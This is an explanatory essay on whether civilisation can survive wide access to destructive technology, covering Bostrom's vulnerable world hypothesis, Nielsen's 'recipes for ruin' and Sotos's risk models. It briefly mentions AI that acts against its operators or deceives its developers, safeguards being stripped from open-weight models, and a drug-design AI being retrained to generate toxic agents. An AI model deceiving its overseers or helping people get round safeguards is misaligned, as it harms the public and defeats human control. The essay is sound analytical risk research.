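# Widespread access to destructive technology and how much of it civilisation can survive

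## The argument and what it assumes

Research on global catastrophic risk covers events that could kill a large share of humanity or set civilisation back by decades. Part of the field concerns widespread access to destructive technology, where ordinary people and small groups gain the means to do great harm that only a few governments and specialists once had. Most examples in recent writing on the subject come from biology and artificial intelligence, but the reasoning applies to any technology and predates both genetic engineering and the personal computer.

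The central argument has four premises:

1. Tools that help people also raise the amount of destruction one person can cause.
2. Competition between suppliers makes such tools cheaper and more widely available.
3. Some level of destructive capability is too high for everyone to hold safely.
4. Nothing in the market keeps the capability in everyone's hands below that level.

Conclusion: unless something other than the market intervenes, the tools in general circulation will at some point exceed what civilisation can survive.

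Destructive capability here means having the knowledge, materials and skill to cause harm on a given scale. Someone who has read about a weapon but could not build one does not have this capability.

Premise 1 rests on dual use, which means that the same knowledge or equipment serves both beneficial and harmful ends. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes an example from drug design. In 2022, researchers took an AI system built to find non-toxic medicines and changed it to reward toxicity. Within six hours it had generated computer designs for 40,000 candidate chemical agents. In *Which Future?* (2026), the physicist Michael Nielsen argues more generally that whoever learns to control a system well enough to improve it can very often use the same control to make it worse.

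The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises. Capability could keep rising forever but approach a limit below the dangerous threshold, so the argument must also assume that capability will cross it. The threshold can also rise, because better defences let a society live with more dangerous tools. Premise 3 is hard to deny only in its simplest form, that eight billion people could not each safely hold a button that would end the world. People disagree about whether physics and biology allow anything close to such a button at a price ordinary people can pay.

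In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) uses the phrase "recipe for ruin" for a cheap, simple procedure that a small group with typical education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one today. Nielsen expects that someone will eventually find one, but offers this as an opinion. He suspects that people's views on the question depend on their training, because many economists lack the feel that physicists and chemists have for how much potential lies hidden in matter. The demanding version of premise 3 therefore rests largely on judgement.

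### Why the threshold is not one number

A capable actor is a person or group that could carry out a given destructive act if it chose to. The access threshold is the number of capable actors above which devastation becomes likely. The threshold varies by technology because it depends on how much harm one act does, what share of capable actors would commit it, and how much of the harm defences stop.

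The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), defines civilisational devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. Fifteen per cent of today's population is about 1.2 billion people.

Almost every household on earth owns a kitchen knife. Capable actors number in the billions, some of them do kill with knives, and civilisation carries on, because one attacker can usually kill only a few people before someone intervenes. A truck can kill dozens. Fewer people have one to hand, and bollards protect some of the places where crowds gather. Firearms can also kill dozens, and here the number of capable actors depends heavily on national law. Nielsen's example of what a lone attacker can do today is Anders Behring Breivik, who killed 77 people in Norway in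 2011 with a bomb and guns. It would take more than 15 million attacks on that scale to reach Bostrom's bar. (This settles nothing about gun law, since a society may reasonably refuse to tolerate a level of killing far short of devastation.)

An engineered pandemic is different in kind because a pathogen copies itself, so the harm can spread beyond the people the attacker reaches directly. Civilisation might not survive even one successful release. Suppose, for illustration, that one in a million capable actors would attempt a release in any given year, and that no defences stopped them. With 30,000 capable actors, the expected rate would be about one release every 33 years. With three million, it would be three a year. If defences then stopped 99 of every 100 attempts, the expected rate would return to about one release every 33 years.

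Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that 30,000 people have the talent, training and access to create new pathogens. Presumably fewer people could cause a pandemic, since that takes much more than creating a pathogen. Hendrycks and colleagues also hold that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills. That is true only if newcomers are as willing to use those skills as the people who already have them, and there are reasons to think newcomers may be more willing, or less persistent.

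Some further terms describe what can change these quantities. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a tool than with what they already had, usually the internet. Uplift for novices increases the number of capable actors, while uplift for experts mostly increases the harm each of them could do. An open-weight model is an AI model whose parameters anyone can download, run and alter. Its developer cannot recall it, and anyone with a copy can train it further and remove its safeguards, so any increase it causes in the number of capable actors is permanent.

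The offence–defence balance is how hard it is to do harm compared with how hard it is to prevent or absorb it. It varies a great deal between fields. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, worries most about biology, because pathogens spread on their own while detection, vaccination and treatment have to be organised across whole populations. The omicron variant of Covid had infected a quarter of the United States and half of Europe within 100 days of its detection and sequencing, according to Hendrycks and colleagues. Amodei is more hopeful about computer security, where defenders might keep up with attackers if they invest enough.

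Defences against destructive technology have mostly succeeded so far. Nielsen points out that individuals have grown steadily more powerful over the past four centuries while violence between people has declined, and he credits norms and institutions that increased what he calls the supply of safety. Fire is his best example. Anyone can buy matches, and nobody tries to make matches that can't burn down a house. Societies instead made the surroundings safer with building codes, fire-resistant materials, alarms and fire brigades, at a cost that Nielsen puts at more than $300 billion a year in the United States as of 2014. This is good evidence that a society can live with widespread access to a dangerous tool. It is weaker evidence about tools that arrive quickly or cause harm that spreads worldwide, because fire codes took generations to develop and fires don't cross oceans.

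### From von Neumann to the AI debate

The classic statement of Premise 1 is *Can we survive technology?* by the mathematician John von Neumann (1955). Von Neumann wrote it for a *Fortune* magazine series about America in 1980, and The Free Press notes how much it differed from the cheerful essays around it. He first argued that, since the eighteenth century, industrial societies had coped with the strains of new technology by spreading over more territory and joining into larger political units. He thought that by 1955 the effects of technology were approaching the scale of the earth, which left no room for further expansion.

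Von Neumann argued that the danger came from useful techniques rather than any particular invention, and that the more useful a technique was, the more it could destabilise. He therefore rejected banning the worst ones. Useful and harmful techniques lay too close together to separate, and even military secrecy worked for only about five years. A ban would also have to be enforced everywhere, and an authority capable of that could exist only if the world had already solved its international problems. And prohibition went against the spirit of the industrial age. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

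In the seven decades since, nuclear weapons have spread less than that reasoning might suggest. Bostrom counted nine nuclear-armed states in 2019 and no non-state group believed ever to have had a nuclear weapon. Governments limited the spread chiefly by controlling fissile material, which is hard to make, rather than by keeping the physics secret, so von Neumann's point about knowledge stands. It matters most for technologies that don't require a material that is similarly hard to make.

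Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, moved the argument from states to individuals in *Why the future doesn't need us* (2000). He wrote that nuclear weapons had required rare materials and protected information, and that chemical and biological programmes had tended to need large-scale activity. Genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, he argued, would need neither large facilities nor rare materials, and knowledge alone would be enough to use them. He called the result "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". He added that these technologies could replicate themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

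Joy's claim that "knowledge alone" would be enough to use destructive technology was too strong. Amodei quotes Joy at length, yet accepts that making a biological weapon still takes an enormous amount of expertise. Much of it is tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to pass on in writing. The current debate is largely about whether AI can supply this tacit knowledge too.

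Bostrom stated the worry as an explicit hypothesis in 2019 but left open whether it is true. Nielsen has since proposed treating vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous harm but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. By 2026, on this view, smaller actors could plausibly use bioengineering to cause world-changing destruction with far fewer resources.

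The AI debate had focused mainly on machines that escape human control. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), Nielsen argued that the deeper problem is the power that artificial superintelligence (ASI) confers and the barriers it lowers, whoever directs it. Amodei made a similar case in January 2026. He fears that a model could guide an average person through a long, error-prone process over weeks or months, much as technical support helps someone fix a broken computer.

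The objection Amodei rates highest is that violent people may never use the technology, even when they can. Many lack the patience, and a disease is hard to aim and may infect the person who releases it. Amodei considers this weak protection, because a rare motive needs to appear only once. That reply works for acts where a single success is catastrophic, but is much less convincing for weaker weapons, which would cause devastation only if a great many people were willing to use them. Amodei also thinks attacks probably won't come as soon as they become widely possible, but worries about the total risk across millions of people and several years.

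By autumn 2026, access had become a practical business question. *"I take responsibility": Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026) reported Amodei's statement that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months. A month earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had warned that a commercially driven race to the bottom could make misuse and other risks more acute, a claim close to premise 4.

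But Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, also describes market-like forces that push the other way. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice won them over, and he reports that those companies almost always become more interested in it. This account comes from the head of a company that sells the technology, but the mechanism is believable. If it works as described, premise 4 is too absolute, since competition for staff and customers is part of the market. But this pressure has little effect on a supplier who does not mind a bad reputation, and one such supplier can be enough to make a capability widely available. Amodei also calls for legislation. The objection still leaves room for a weaker premise 4, that market pressure cannot be relied on to keep capability below the line.

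### War between states and AI acting on its own

Von Neumann mainly feared war, and his preferred solution, ending war as an instrument of national policy, would do nothing about a doomsday cult. A war between nuclear powers involves a few capable actors who may each have strong reasons to strike, whereas widespread access creates many capable actors, hardly any of whom has a reason to act. Bostrom illustrates the difference by supposing that each actor has a one-in-a-million chance of being willing to attack. That would not be very alarming with a handful of governments, but hundreds of millions of people would include hundreds of attackers. Deterrence also works badly against what Bostrom calls the apocalyptic residual, the small share of people who would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them.

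AI that acts against its operators' wishes is a separate danger from misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues list malicious use, rogue AI, competitive races and accidents inside organisations as separate risks. Amodei begins discussing misuse by supposing that the control problem has been solved and that AI systems do what people want. Misuse would still be a danger, because a perfectly obedient system would also obey a murderer. Amodei treats the use of AI by governments and other large actors to seize power as a further risk, and considers it probably the more worrying of the two.

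Nielsen separates these categories less sharply and treats loss of control as a special case of a vulnerable world. An event in one category can lead to an event in another. For example, a small nuclear attack by a rogue group could set off a full nuclear exchange between states. The categories still require different evidence, because whether a model would deceive its developers has little bearing on whether it could teach a beginner to grow a virus.

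### Which evidence bears on which premise

Controlled trials test premise 1 for AI by measuring uplift, comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only the internet. Records of misuse of deployed systems test premise 1 under real conditions and also show what people with bad intentions attempt. Prices and the conduct of competing firms are relevant to premises 2 and 4.

The support for premise 3 is the most varied and the least direct. Thought experiments can show that a capability too dangerous for everyone to have is conceivable, and mathematical models can be used to calculate how the threshold changes as the number of capable actors grows. Neither can show what share of people would use such a capability to cause destruction. The main evidence for that is the historical record of people who had the means, which is thin for the worst weapons. Expert forecasts mostly concern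 timing and probability.

Tests of barriers, such as DNA order screening and AI model safeguards, provide evidence on whether the "unless" condition in the conclusion is met. If the barriers hold, the devastation might never come, even if all four premises are true.

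## Thought experiments about easy mass destruction

Nobody can safely test whether a given level of destructive power is too dangerous for everyone to have, because a positive result would be a catastrophe. Much of the argument for premise 3 therefore uses imagined cases. The best known is Bostrom's "easy nukes", which starts from a real event.

### A bomb made from glass, metal and a battery

On 12 September 1933, the physicist Leo Szilard read in a newspaper that Ernest Rutherford, a founder of nuclear physics, had dismissed the idea of getting useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction, the basis of both reactors and bombs. Nobody knew in 1933 that a bomb would need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened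 if a battery, a metal object and some glass had been enough to make one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, so he would have needed other physicists to stop publishing anything that led towards it. Few would have stopped without being told why, but telling them would have spread the secret. Their silence could only have delayed its rediscovery, because each advance in physics would have made the remaining step easier, until an inventive student could take it.

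Suppose instead that Szilard persuades President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside a few secure laboratories. The government can't explain the ban without giving the secret away. Universities close their physics departments, and the physicists who lose their jobs speculate about the reason. Some work it out and reveal it to impress colleagues, or somebody who opposes the ban publishes it. (The American magazine *The Progressive* published hydrogen bomb secrets in the late 1970s, despite a legal challenge from the Department of Energy.) Scientists abroad, where the ban doesn't apply, make the discovery independently. In general, if people each have some independent chance of releasing a secret, the chance that at least one does approaches certainty as their number grows.

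Once bombs had destroyed a few cities, governments could probably win support for confiscating the glass, metal and batteries used to make them. But no civilisation can give up metal. Police could seize windowpanes and batteries, yet pieces of glass would remain scattered everywhere and some people would already have hidden batteries. In Bostrom's optimistic ending, people have abandoned the cities and live without glass or electricity, under constant surveillance and the threat of on-the-spot execution for possessing banned materials. In his pessimistic ending, factions fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody can build another. Anyone who later relearned how to make glass and generate electricity could start the cycle again.

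Confiscation fails here only because Bostrom chose ingredients that are in every house. In real history, knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons also spread, but control of a scarce material kept the number of nuclear powers low. The thought experiment is therefore about technologies that have no scarce ingredient, and how worrying it is depends on whether a sufficiently destructive one exists. The cost of energy does not rule one out. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, calculates that the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost roughly $50,000 if bought as wholesale electricity. The B83, a large American bomb, costs even less, about $8,000 per kilotonne including research and testing.

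### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies and grey balls are mixed or moderately harmful ones. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is, informally, that the urn contains at least one black ball.

His exact version is a conditional. If technological development continues, people will at some point attain a set of capabilities that makes the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three parts:

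1. **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot monitor and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for individuals or small groups to break the law, even where over 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems or protect global commons, especially when vital national security interests are at stake.
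3. **Diverse motivations.** There are many actors, both people and states, with a recognisably human range of motives. Many act largely out of self-interest, and a few, the apocalyptic residual, would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Bostrom sets a high threshold for devastation. A death toll of 15 per cent of the world's population would be more than double the share killed by both world wars and the Spanish flu combined. His economic threshold is a lasting fall in world GDP of more than half, whereas the Great Depression reduced it by an estimated 15 per cent or less. He still sets the threshold well below extinction, because he wants to know when the harm would be bad enough to outweigh reasonable objections to drastic remedies.

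A vulnerable world is not necessarily doomed. It could leave the default condition through the much stronger policing and global governance that Bostrom discusses as remedies, or a protective technology could close the vulnerability. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but that it would be unreasonable to be "at all confident" that it is false. Others had expressed similar ideas less precisely. On the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, the entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* traces an early version to a speech about the atomic bomb that Bertrand Russell gave in the House of Lords in 1945.

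### Ease against destructiveness

Bostrom calls widespread access to destructive technology a Type-1 vulnerability. Some technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the "apocalyptic residual", the people who would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves, makes devastation extremely likely. This assumes the "semi-anarchic default condition", a world with limited preventive policing, limited global governance and a wide range of human motives. His other types are weapons that powerful actors have an incentive to use (Type-2a), slightly damaging acts that a great many people have an incentive to commit and that together cause devastation (Type-2b), and technologies that cause devastation by accident (Type-0).

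Ease and destructiveness trade off against each other. The more harm a single incident does, the harder the technology can be to use and still create a Type-1 vulnerability. Bostrom compares several imagined cases:

| Scenario | What it takes | What one success does | Type-1 vulnerability? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very easy nukes | Anyone, one afternoon at the kitchen sink | Produces a portable thermonuclear weapon | Definitely |
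| Easy nukes | One person or a small group, with common materials | Destroys a city | Yes |
| Moderately easy nukes | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Produces one bulky bomb of a few kilotonnes | Perhaps not |
| Moderately easy bio-doom | Five semi-skilled people, one year | Kills billions from a single release | Yes |

The two "moderately easy" cases require the same effort. If each small bomb killed 50,000 people, to take an illustrative figure, it would take 24,000 bombs to kill 15 per cent of today's population, and Bostrom thinks most cities could escape. World GDP might halve much sooner if people fled the cities. In the biological case, one success anywhere is enough to cause destruction on that scale. Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years, and notes that the Aum Shinrikyo cult and Al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

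In "easy nukes", hundreds of strangers could devastate civilisation by each destroying one city, without coordinating. A single attacker would find it very hard to build hundreds of bombs and get them into hundreds of cities. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred from such an attack, which would be over 8,000 people today. He gives no data for this figure. His closest evidence is a comparison with hackers, some of whom have disabled city services to extort money, and he accepts that far fewer people would use nuclear weapons.

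The trade-off is less simple than the table suggests, because willingness to attack also changes with destructiveness. Bostrom's city bombers include extortionists, people seeking revenge and people who just want to see what would happen. Most of them presumably don't want civilisation to end, so they fall outside his strict definition of the apocalyptic residual. A pathogen that kills billions would probably kill many people the attacker cares about, which should shrink the pool of willing attackers. In "moderately easy bio-doom", five willing attackers also have to find each other and keep working for a year. When each attack is more destructive, fewer need to succeed, but fewer people would probably attempt one, and thought experiments can't settle which effect is larger.

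### Recipes for ruin

Bostrom's example needs different physics from ours. Nielsen looked for one that might be possible in our universe, to show how a recipe for ruin could exist without a civilisation suspecting it. He imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a very thin coat of magnesium oxide. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would hardly know what fire was. But magnesium burns hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and use its oxygen. Someone who made a little oxygen and an intense spark could set the sand alight, and the fire would spread across the planet. The inhabitants would find this idea absurd until they understood the chemistry, and then starting the fire would be trivial.

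Nielsen has made only basic checks of the chemistry. One could also ask why lightning or a meteorite hadn't lit the sand long before anyone evolved there. The example still shows that people can be entirely unaware of a danger because they don't yet understand the relevant science. In a real case, Admiral William Leahy, the US armed forces' chief of staff in 1945, said the atomic bomb would never go off. Leahy had taught physics and chemistry and knew the navy's explosives well, but nothing in that experience suggested that pieces of metal small enough for a person to carry could destroy a city.

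Nielsen decided that a civilisation's circumstances help determine whether recipes for ruin exist, after first thinking that the laws of physics and its level of technology settled the question. For example, a pathogen that would devastate one population might do nothing to another that is already immune. The order of inventions also matters. His later essay on wise optimism gives the example of whether an effective missile shield arrives before or after many countries have large numbers of intercontinental missiles. He calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely difficult to defend against in any surroundings. One example would be a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, though he considers this implausible. He takes easily made self-replicating machines more seriously.

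If a recipe for ruin depends on its surroundings, a society can make it harmless by building defences first. Only a dominant recipe would force the society to suppress a whole branch of research. Nobody knows whether any dominant recipes exist.

Nielsen calls the rival view the Friendly World Hypothesis. It holds that people are extremely unlikely to attain capabilities that make the end of civilisation near-inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He deliberately did not define it as the negation of Bostrom's hypothesis, and he expects most positions to lie between the two. One gap between them is that Nielsen writes of civilisation being extinguished, a much higher bar than Bostrom's 15 per cent. Nielsen says he implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life, and that this belief underlies the usual approach to science, in which governments ban leaded petrol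 but not the basic chemistry behind it. He finds that many technologists decline to consider whether recipes for ruin are possible, and so in effect choose the friendly view without arguing for it.

### Would we already be dead?

A common objection is that if mass destruction could be that easy, it would already have happened and nobody would be here to discuss it. Nielsen compares this to an argument about ice-nine, the fictional form of water in Kurt Vonnegut's *Cat's Cradle* that freezes any water it touches. If ice-nine were possible, the argument goes, some would have formed by chance during the Earth's history.

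Nielsen accepts that this has some force. But water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that billions of years of chance have produced only a tiny fraction of them. A person who understood water well would look where the dangerous arrangements were likely to be instead of searching at random. New weapons usually come from this kind of directed search. Physicists built an atomic bomb within twelve years of Szilard's walk, though no natural process on Earth had produced one in four and a half billion years.

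The objection is stronger when it appeals to human history. Scientists have searched deliberately for centuries and have found nothing that let a small group devastate civilisation. Survivors will always look back on a history of survival, which is a good reason to discount the absence of past human extinctions. It is a much weaker reason to discount the scientific record, because up to 85 per cent of people could survive an event that met Bostrom's threshold for devastation, and they would remember it. The record is therefore evidence that no recipe for ruin was easy for past science to find. It is much weaker evidence about techniques that depend on knowledge or equipment nobody has had yet.

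### Does the urn assume its conclusion?

Bostrom writes that if there is a black ball in the urn, continued research will eventually reach it. An ordinary urn can be emptied, but Nielsen suspects that most possible technologies will never be discovered, because there are exponentially many ways to arrange matter and information. If so, a black ball could stay in the urn forever. That would satisfy Bostrom's informal statement, that the urn contains a black ball, but not his exact one, that people will at some point attain the dangerous capabilities.

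The urn metaphor also gives each ball a fixed colour, which conflicts with Nielsen's point about surroundings, and treats inventors as drawing blindly. Bostrom acknowledges the second problem. He proposes balls whose texture hints at their colour, elastic bands that pull some balls out along with others, and a crowd of prospectors instead of a single careful hand.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković does not think these repairs go far enough. *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* argues that Bostrom's urn suits philosophical thought experiments but is a suspect model of the real world, where engineers develop each technology in steps from neighbouring ones. Ćirković also objects to Bostrom's claim that humanity has avoided a black ball through luck, because luck is notoriously hard to prove. His most serious objection is that the condition "if technological development continues"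 is ambiguous and seems to beg the question. In his view, Bostrom assumes that development is close to anarchic and then asks how to police the results, when societies could direct development at the source by mapping which technologies are dangerous.

The charge of circularity is only partly right. Bostrom's exact statement doesn't mention randomness, and a dangerous technology could come from people who know precisely what they are looking for. It is hard to see how Ćirković's map could avoid Szilard's dilemma, because a public map of dangerous technologies would show everyone where to look. But he is right that the urn provides no evidence, since anyone who pictures an urn with a black ball in it has already accepted most of what is in dispute.

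Cremer and Kemp (2024) similarly criticise the dominant approach to existential risk for an apparent commitment to technological determinism. Bostrom argues in defence that the order and timing of inventions can matter even if every possible technology eventually arrives. This is a reasonable answer, but his hypothesis as worded still implies that dangerous capabilities will come at some point, whichever path research takes.

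The "easy nukes" thought experiment suggests that secrecy, research bans and confiscation would probably all fail if a weapon were that destructive and needed only common materials. It can't show how likely such a weapon is. Nielsen points out that the hypothesis also isn't testable in the usual sense, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even inventing a recipe for ruin would not prove that catastrophe had been near-inevitable. He argues that past surprises such as fire, nuclear weapons and pandemics should still make people cautious. They should, but a list of dangerous surprises is a poor guide to how often surprises are dangerous unless someone also counts the harmless ones.

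### Hanson's doubts and other criticism

*Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, by the economist Robin Hanson (2018), responded to an early version of Bostrom's paper. Hanson had not yet seen a data series showing that small groups could do ever more damage with guns, bombs, germs, planes or computers, as many people in the technology industry were claiming. He later added a 2012 remark by the technology writer Kevin Kelly that a person working alone can kill no more people today than 2,000 years ago. He also quoted Anders Sandberg, then Bostrom's colleague at Oxford, who had found no strong trend in the damage small actors could do. Sandberg had plotted a standard index of weapon lethality, which rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb. But the AK-47 and nuclear weapons were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons needed large support teams.

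These are good reasons to doubt that individuals have been growing steadily more dangerous. They are weaker against the hypothesis itself, which Hanson acknowledges Bostrom does not claim is true. In the "easy nukes" scenario, the damage one person could do would have barely changed until the discovery and then jumped, so the absence of a trend gives little reassurance about sudden breakthroughs. It does mean that believers in the hypothesis lack the most natural evidence for it. A reader of Hanson's post objected that cost matters little to thieves, who don't pay to develop what they steal. That is true, although a thief still has to reach the weapon and know how to use it.

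Hanson also worries that "bad cases make bad law". Policy built around extreme and unlikely scenarios may go badly, and extreme scenarios can also support less governance. He thinks Bostrom looks harder for new benefits of stronger governance than for new dangers. Bostrom says he skips most of the downsides because they are already well known, though he names some, including the capture of a world government by a pernicious ideology. That only partly answers Hanson, who was asking about unrecognised downsides.

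Ćirković also criticises Bostrom's treatment of the apocalyptic residual. He argues that its members change over time, so we should ask what experiences put people in it. He suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of these people, which he calls the Ye Wenjie effect, after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. His main evidence is the novel, supported by scholarship on totalitarian movements, so his suggestion is better read as a proposal for research than as a finding.

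Bostrom's partial reply is that shrinking the residual helps less than one might expect. If a new weapon let an average person kill at least a million people, he thinks the number would be about equally likely to be one million, ten million, a hundred million, a billion or everyone. Halving the residual prevents devastation only in the narrow band of cases where the original number of attackers would have been just enough to cause it. He estimates that halving it would reduce Type-1 risk by 5 or 10 per cent. The estimate depends on treating those scales as about equally likely, which is a judgement made without data.

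In *Existential security*, Hobson and Corry (2023) object to how such reasoning can affect politics. In security studies, a threat is direct and looming, whereas a risk may be distant and uncertain. If governments treat risks as threats, they can justify emergency measures against anything that might one day make a catastrophe possible. Hobson and Corry fear that a global security elite would then pursue its own interests in the name of humanity, and they see Bostrom's paper as the most dramatic sign of where this could lead.

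Ćirković replies that Hobson and Corry have misunderstood Bostrom, whose measures become more severe only in proportion to the danger. A commenter on the essay *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* likewise says that Bostrom calls mass surveillance necessary only if a single malicious use of some biotechnology could kill billions. Both are right that Bostrom's claim is conditional, but the commenter states the condition too narrowly. Bostrom says that a general ability to handle Type-1 technologies would require worldwide surveillance. He also argues that there might be only hours or days of warning, so the system might have to exist before anyone had identified a specific danger. Hobson and Corry's objection still holds there, because a government would be building the system in response to a danger that was only possible.

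## Mathematical models of the threshold

Thought experiments do not establish how many capable actors would be too many. Simple mathematical models can turn assumptions about those actors into a numerical estimate, which at least shows how much each assumption matters.

### A civilisation described by two numbers

One such model comes from the search for extraterrestrial life. Astronomers who estimate how many civilisations we might hear from need to know how long a civilisation lasts after developing advanced technology. John Sotos, a physician and US Air Force colonel, suspected that biotechnology might keep that time short.

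The model in Sotos (2018), *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, has two inputs. E is the number of capable actors, and P is the probability that any one of them ends civilisation in a given year. The actors decide independently, they all have the same P, and the first one to act ends civilisation. The median lifetime follows in three steps:

1. The chance that one actor does nothing for a year is 1 − P.
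2. The chance that all E actors do nothing for t years is (1 − P)^(Et). This is the probability that civilisation survives that long.
3. Setting this probability to one half and solving for t gives the median lifetime, ln 0.5 / (E × ln(1 − P)). When P is small, this is very close to 0.693 / (EP).

The danger starts well before the median. One in a hundred such civilisations would end within about a seventieth of the median lifetime.

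Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, set P at one in a million and tried several definitions of who counts as capable. The last two lifetimes below come from applying the same formula to his counts.

| Who counts as capable | Capable actors | Median lifetime |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of at least five papers on genetic techniques, 2008–2015 | 180,000 | 3.8 years |
| People and families with at least $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 years |
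| People and families with at least $10 billion | 228 | About 3,000 years |
| People and families with at least $50 billion | About 24 | About 29,000 years |

The first row assumes that knowledge is enough, and the others assume that an attacker also needs money to hire scientists and buy equipment. Neither assumption gives a true count of capable actors. Many people who publish on genetic techniques could not build a dangerous virus, and Sotos accepts that far fewer than 180,000 were engineering organisms. A billionaire would have to hire a team without any of them raising the alarm.

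We can also check the first row against events. If there had been 180,000 capable actors since the end of 2015, each with a one-in-a-million chance per year of destroying civilisation, it would have had only about a 14 per cent chance of lasting until the end of 2026. Its survival is therefore mild evidence that the first row is too pessimistic. It is almost no evidence about the second row, which gave a 97 per cent chance of surviving this long.

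Sotos mainly argued in 2021 that a superintelligent AI would add little to the danger if many humans could already end civilisation. One more capable actor shortens the median lifetime by 28 days when there are already 3,000, but by less than seven hours when there are 30,000. Each newcomer still adds one in a million to the yearly risk. The loss per newcomer shrinks only because the median lifetime is already much shorter, so these figures would not justify a supplier in arguing that one more customer hardly matters.

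### Turning the formula round

An access threshold needs the calculation to run the other way, from a tolerable risk to a number of actors. It also helps to separate trying from succeeding. Let P now be the yearly probability that a capable actor attempts an attack, s the share of attempts that succeed, and h the yearly risk of devastation that society will tolerate. As long as the risk is small, it is roughly E × P × s, so the threshold is:

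E = h / (Ps)

Suppose society tolerates a risk of one in 10,000 a year, which adds up to about 1 per cent over a century. The thresholds are then:

| Yearly chance that an actor tries | Threshold if every attempt succeeds | Threshold if one in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One in 10,000 | 1 | 100 |
| One in a million | 100 | 10,000 |
| One in 100 million | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the middle row, a society that stopped 99 per cent of attempts could tolerate 10,000 capable actors instead of 100. That is a large gain, but 10,000 is still a small number for a technology on general sale. If several technologies could cause devastation, their risks add together, and the technology with the largest number of capable actors will usually account for most of the total.

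Sotos mostly holds E, the number of capable actors, constant, but he calculates that a median lifetime of 600 years falls to about 190 if E grows by 1 per cent a year. Digital tools could spread much faster than that.

If the number of capable actors doubles every two years, it grows tenfold in about 6.6 years (3.3 doublings). Defences that are ten times better raise the threshold tenfold, so they delay crossing the threshold by about 6.6 years. Defences a hundred times better would delay it by only 13.3 years. To stay below the threshold, defenders would have to halve the share of successful attacks every two years for as long as the growth continued.

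The two-year doubling time is only an illustration. Growth at that rate could not last, because the number of actors would rise from 100 to the world's entire population within about 53 years. The delay calculation is still more reliable than the threshold itself, because P and h cancel out and the result depends only on how fast access spreads and how much defences improve.

AI could shorten the doubling time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI is likely to drive a century's worth of technological progress in less than a decade. If the spread of dangerous capabilities also sped up tenfold, defences ten times better would gain only eight months. AI would speed up defensive research too, but the paper points out that human decisions and institutional timetables are hard to accelerate, and deploying a defence usually depends on both.

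A society could cross the threshold without any dramatic event. In this example, the yearly risk would be one in 10,000 at the crossing, 1 per cent about 13 years later and 10 per cent after 20 years. Most societies that crossed it would therefore go several years without a catastrophe, and during that time the people who had warned about it would seem to have been wrong.

### Where the assumptions fail

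**Equal willingness.** People differ enormously in how likely they are to attempt mass murder. Sotos shows that the model can easily account for this by adding up everyone's individual probabilities instead of multiplying E by P. The sum can be very different from an estimate based on a typical actor. If one capable actor were certain to act within the year, it would make no difference how peaceful all the others were. If one of the 2,755 billionaires had a 15 per cent yearly chance of ending civilisation, the median lifetime would fall from 251 years to 4.2.

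Sotos gives the example of someone who acquires the skills specifically to end civilisation. Difficult training filters out some such people. A doctorate in virology takes years, and most people who finish one want to do virology. A tool that made the training unnecessary would also remove this filter, so P could rise at the same time as E.

**Independence.** The formula treats each actor's chance of attacking as independent from year to year, but people's characters persist. Suppose that one capable actor in a million is certain to attack within the first year and the rest never will. With 10,000 capable actors, the risk in that year is about 1 per cent, as in Sotos's model. But if no attack occurs, none of the 10,000 is an attacker, and the same group poses no risk in later years. Sotos's model would give a civilisation with this group a median lifetime of 69 years.

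Willingness to attack is presumably only partly stable, since people can become radicalised or ill. But to the extent that it is stable, the risk comes more from giving new people access than from the passage of time. Attackers can also copy one another, which would make attacks cluster, and a failed attack could prompt a crackdown that prevents the next.

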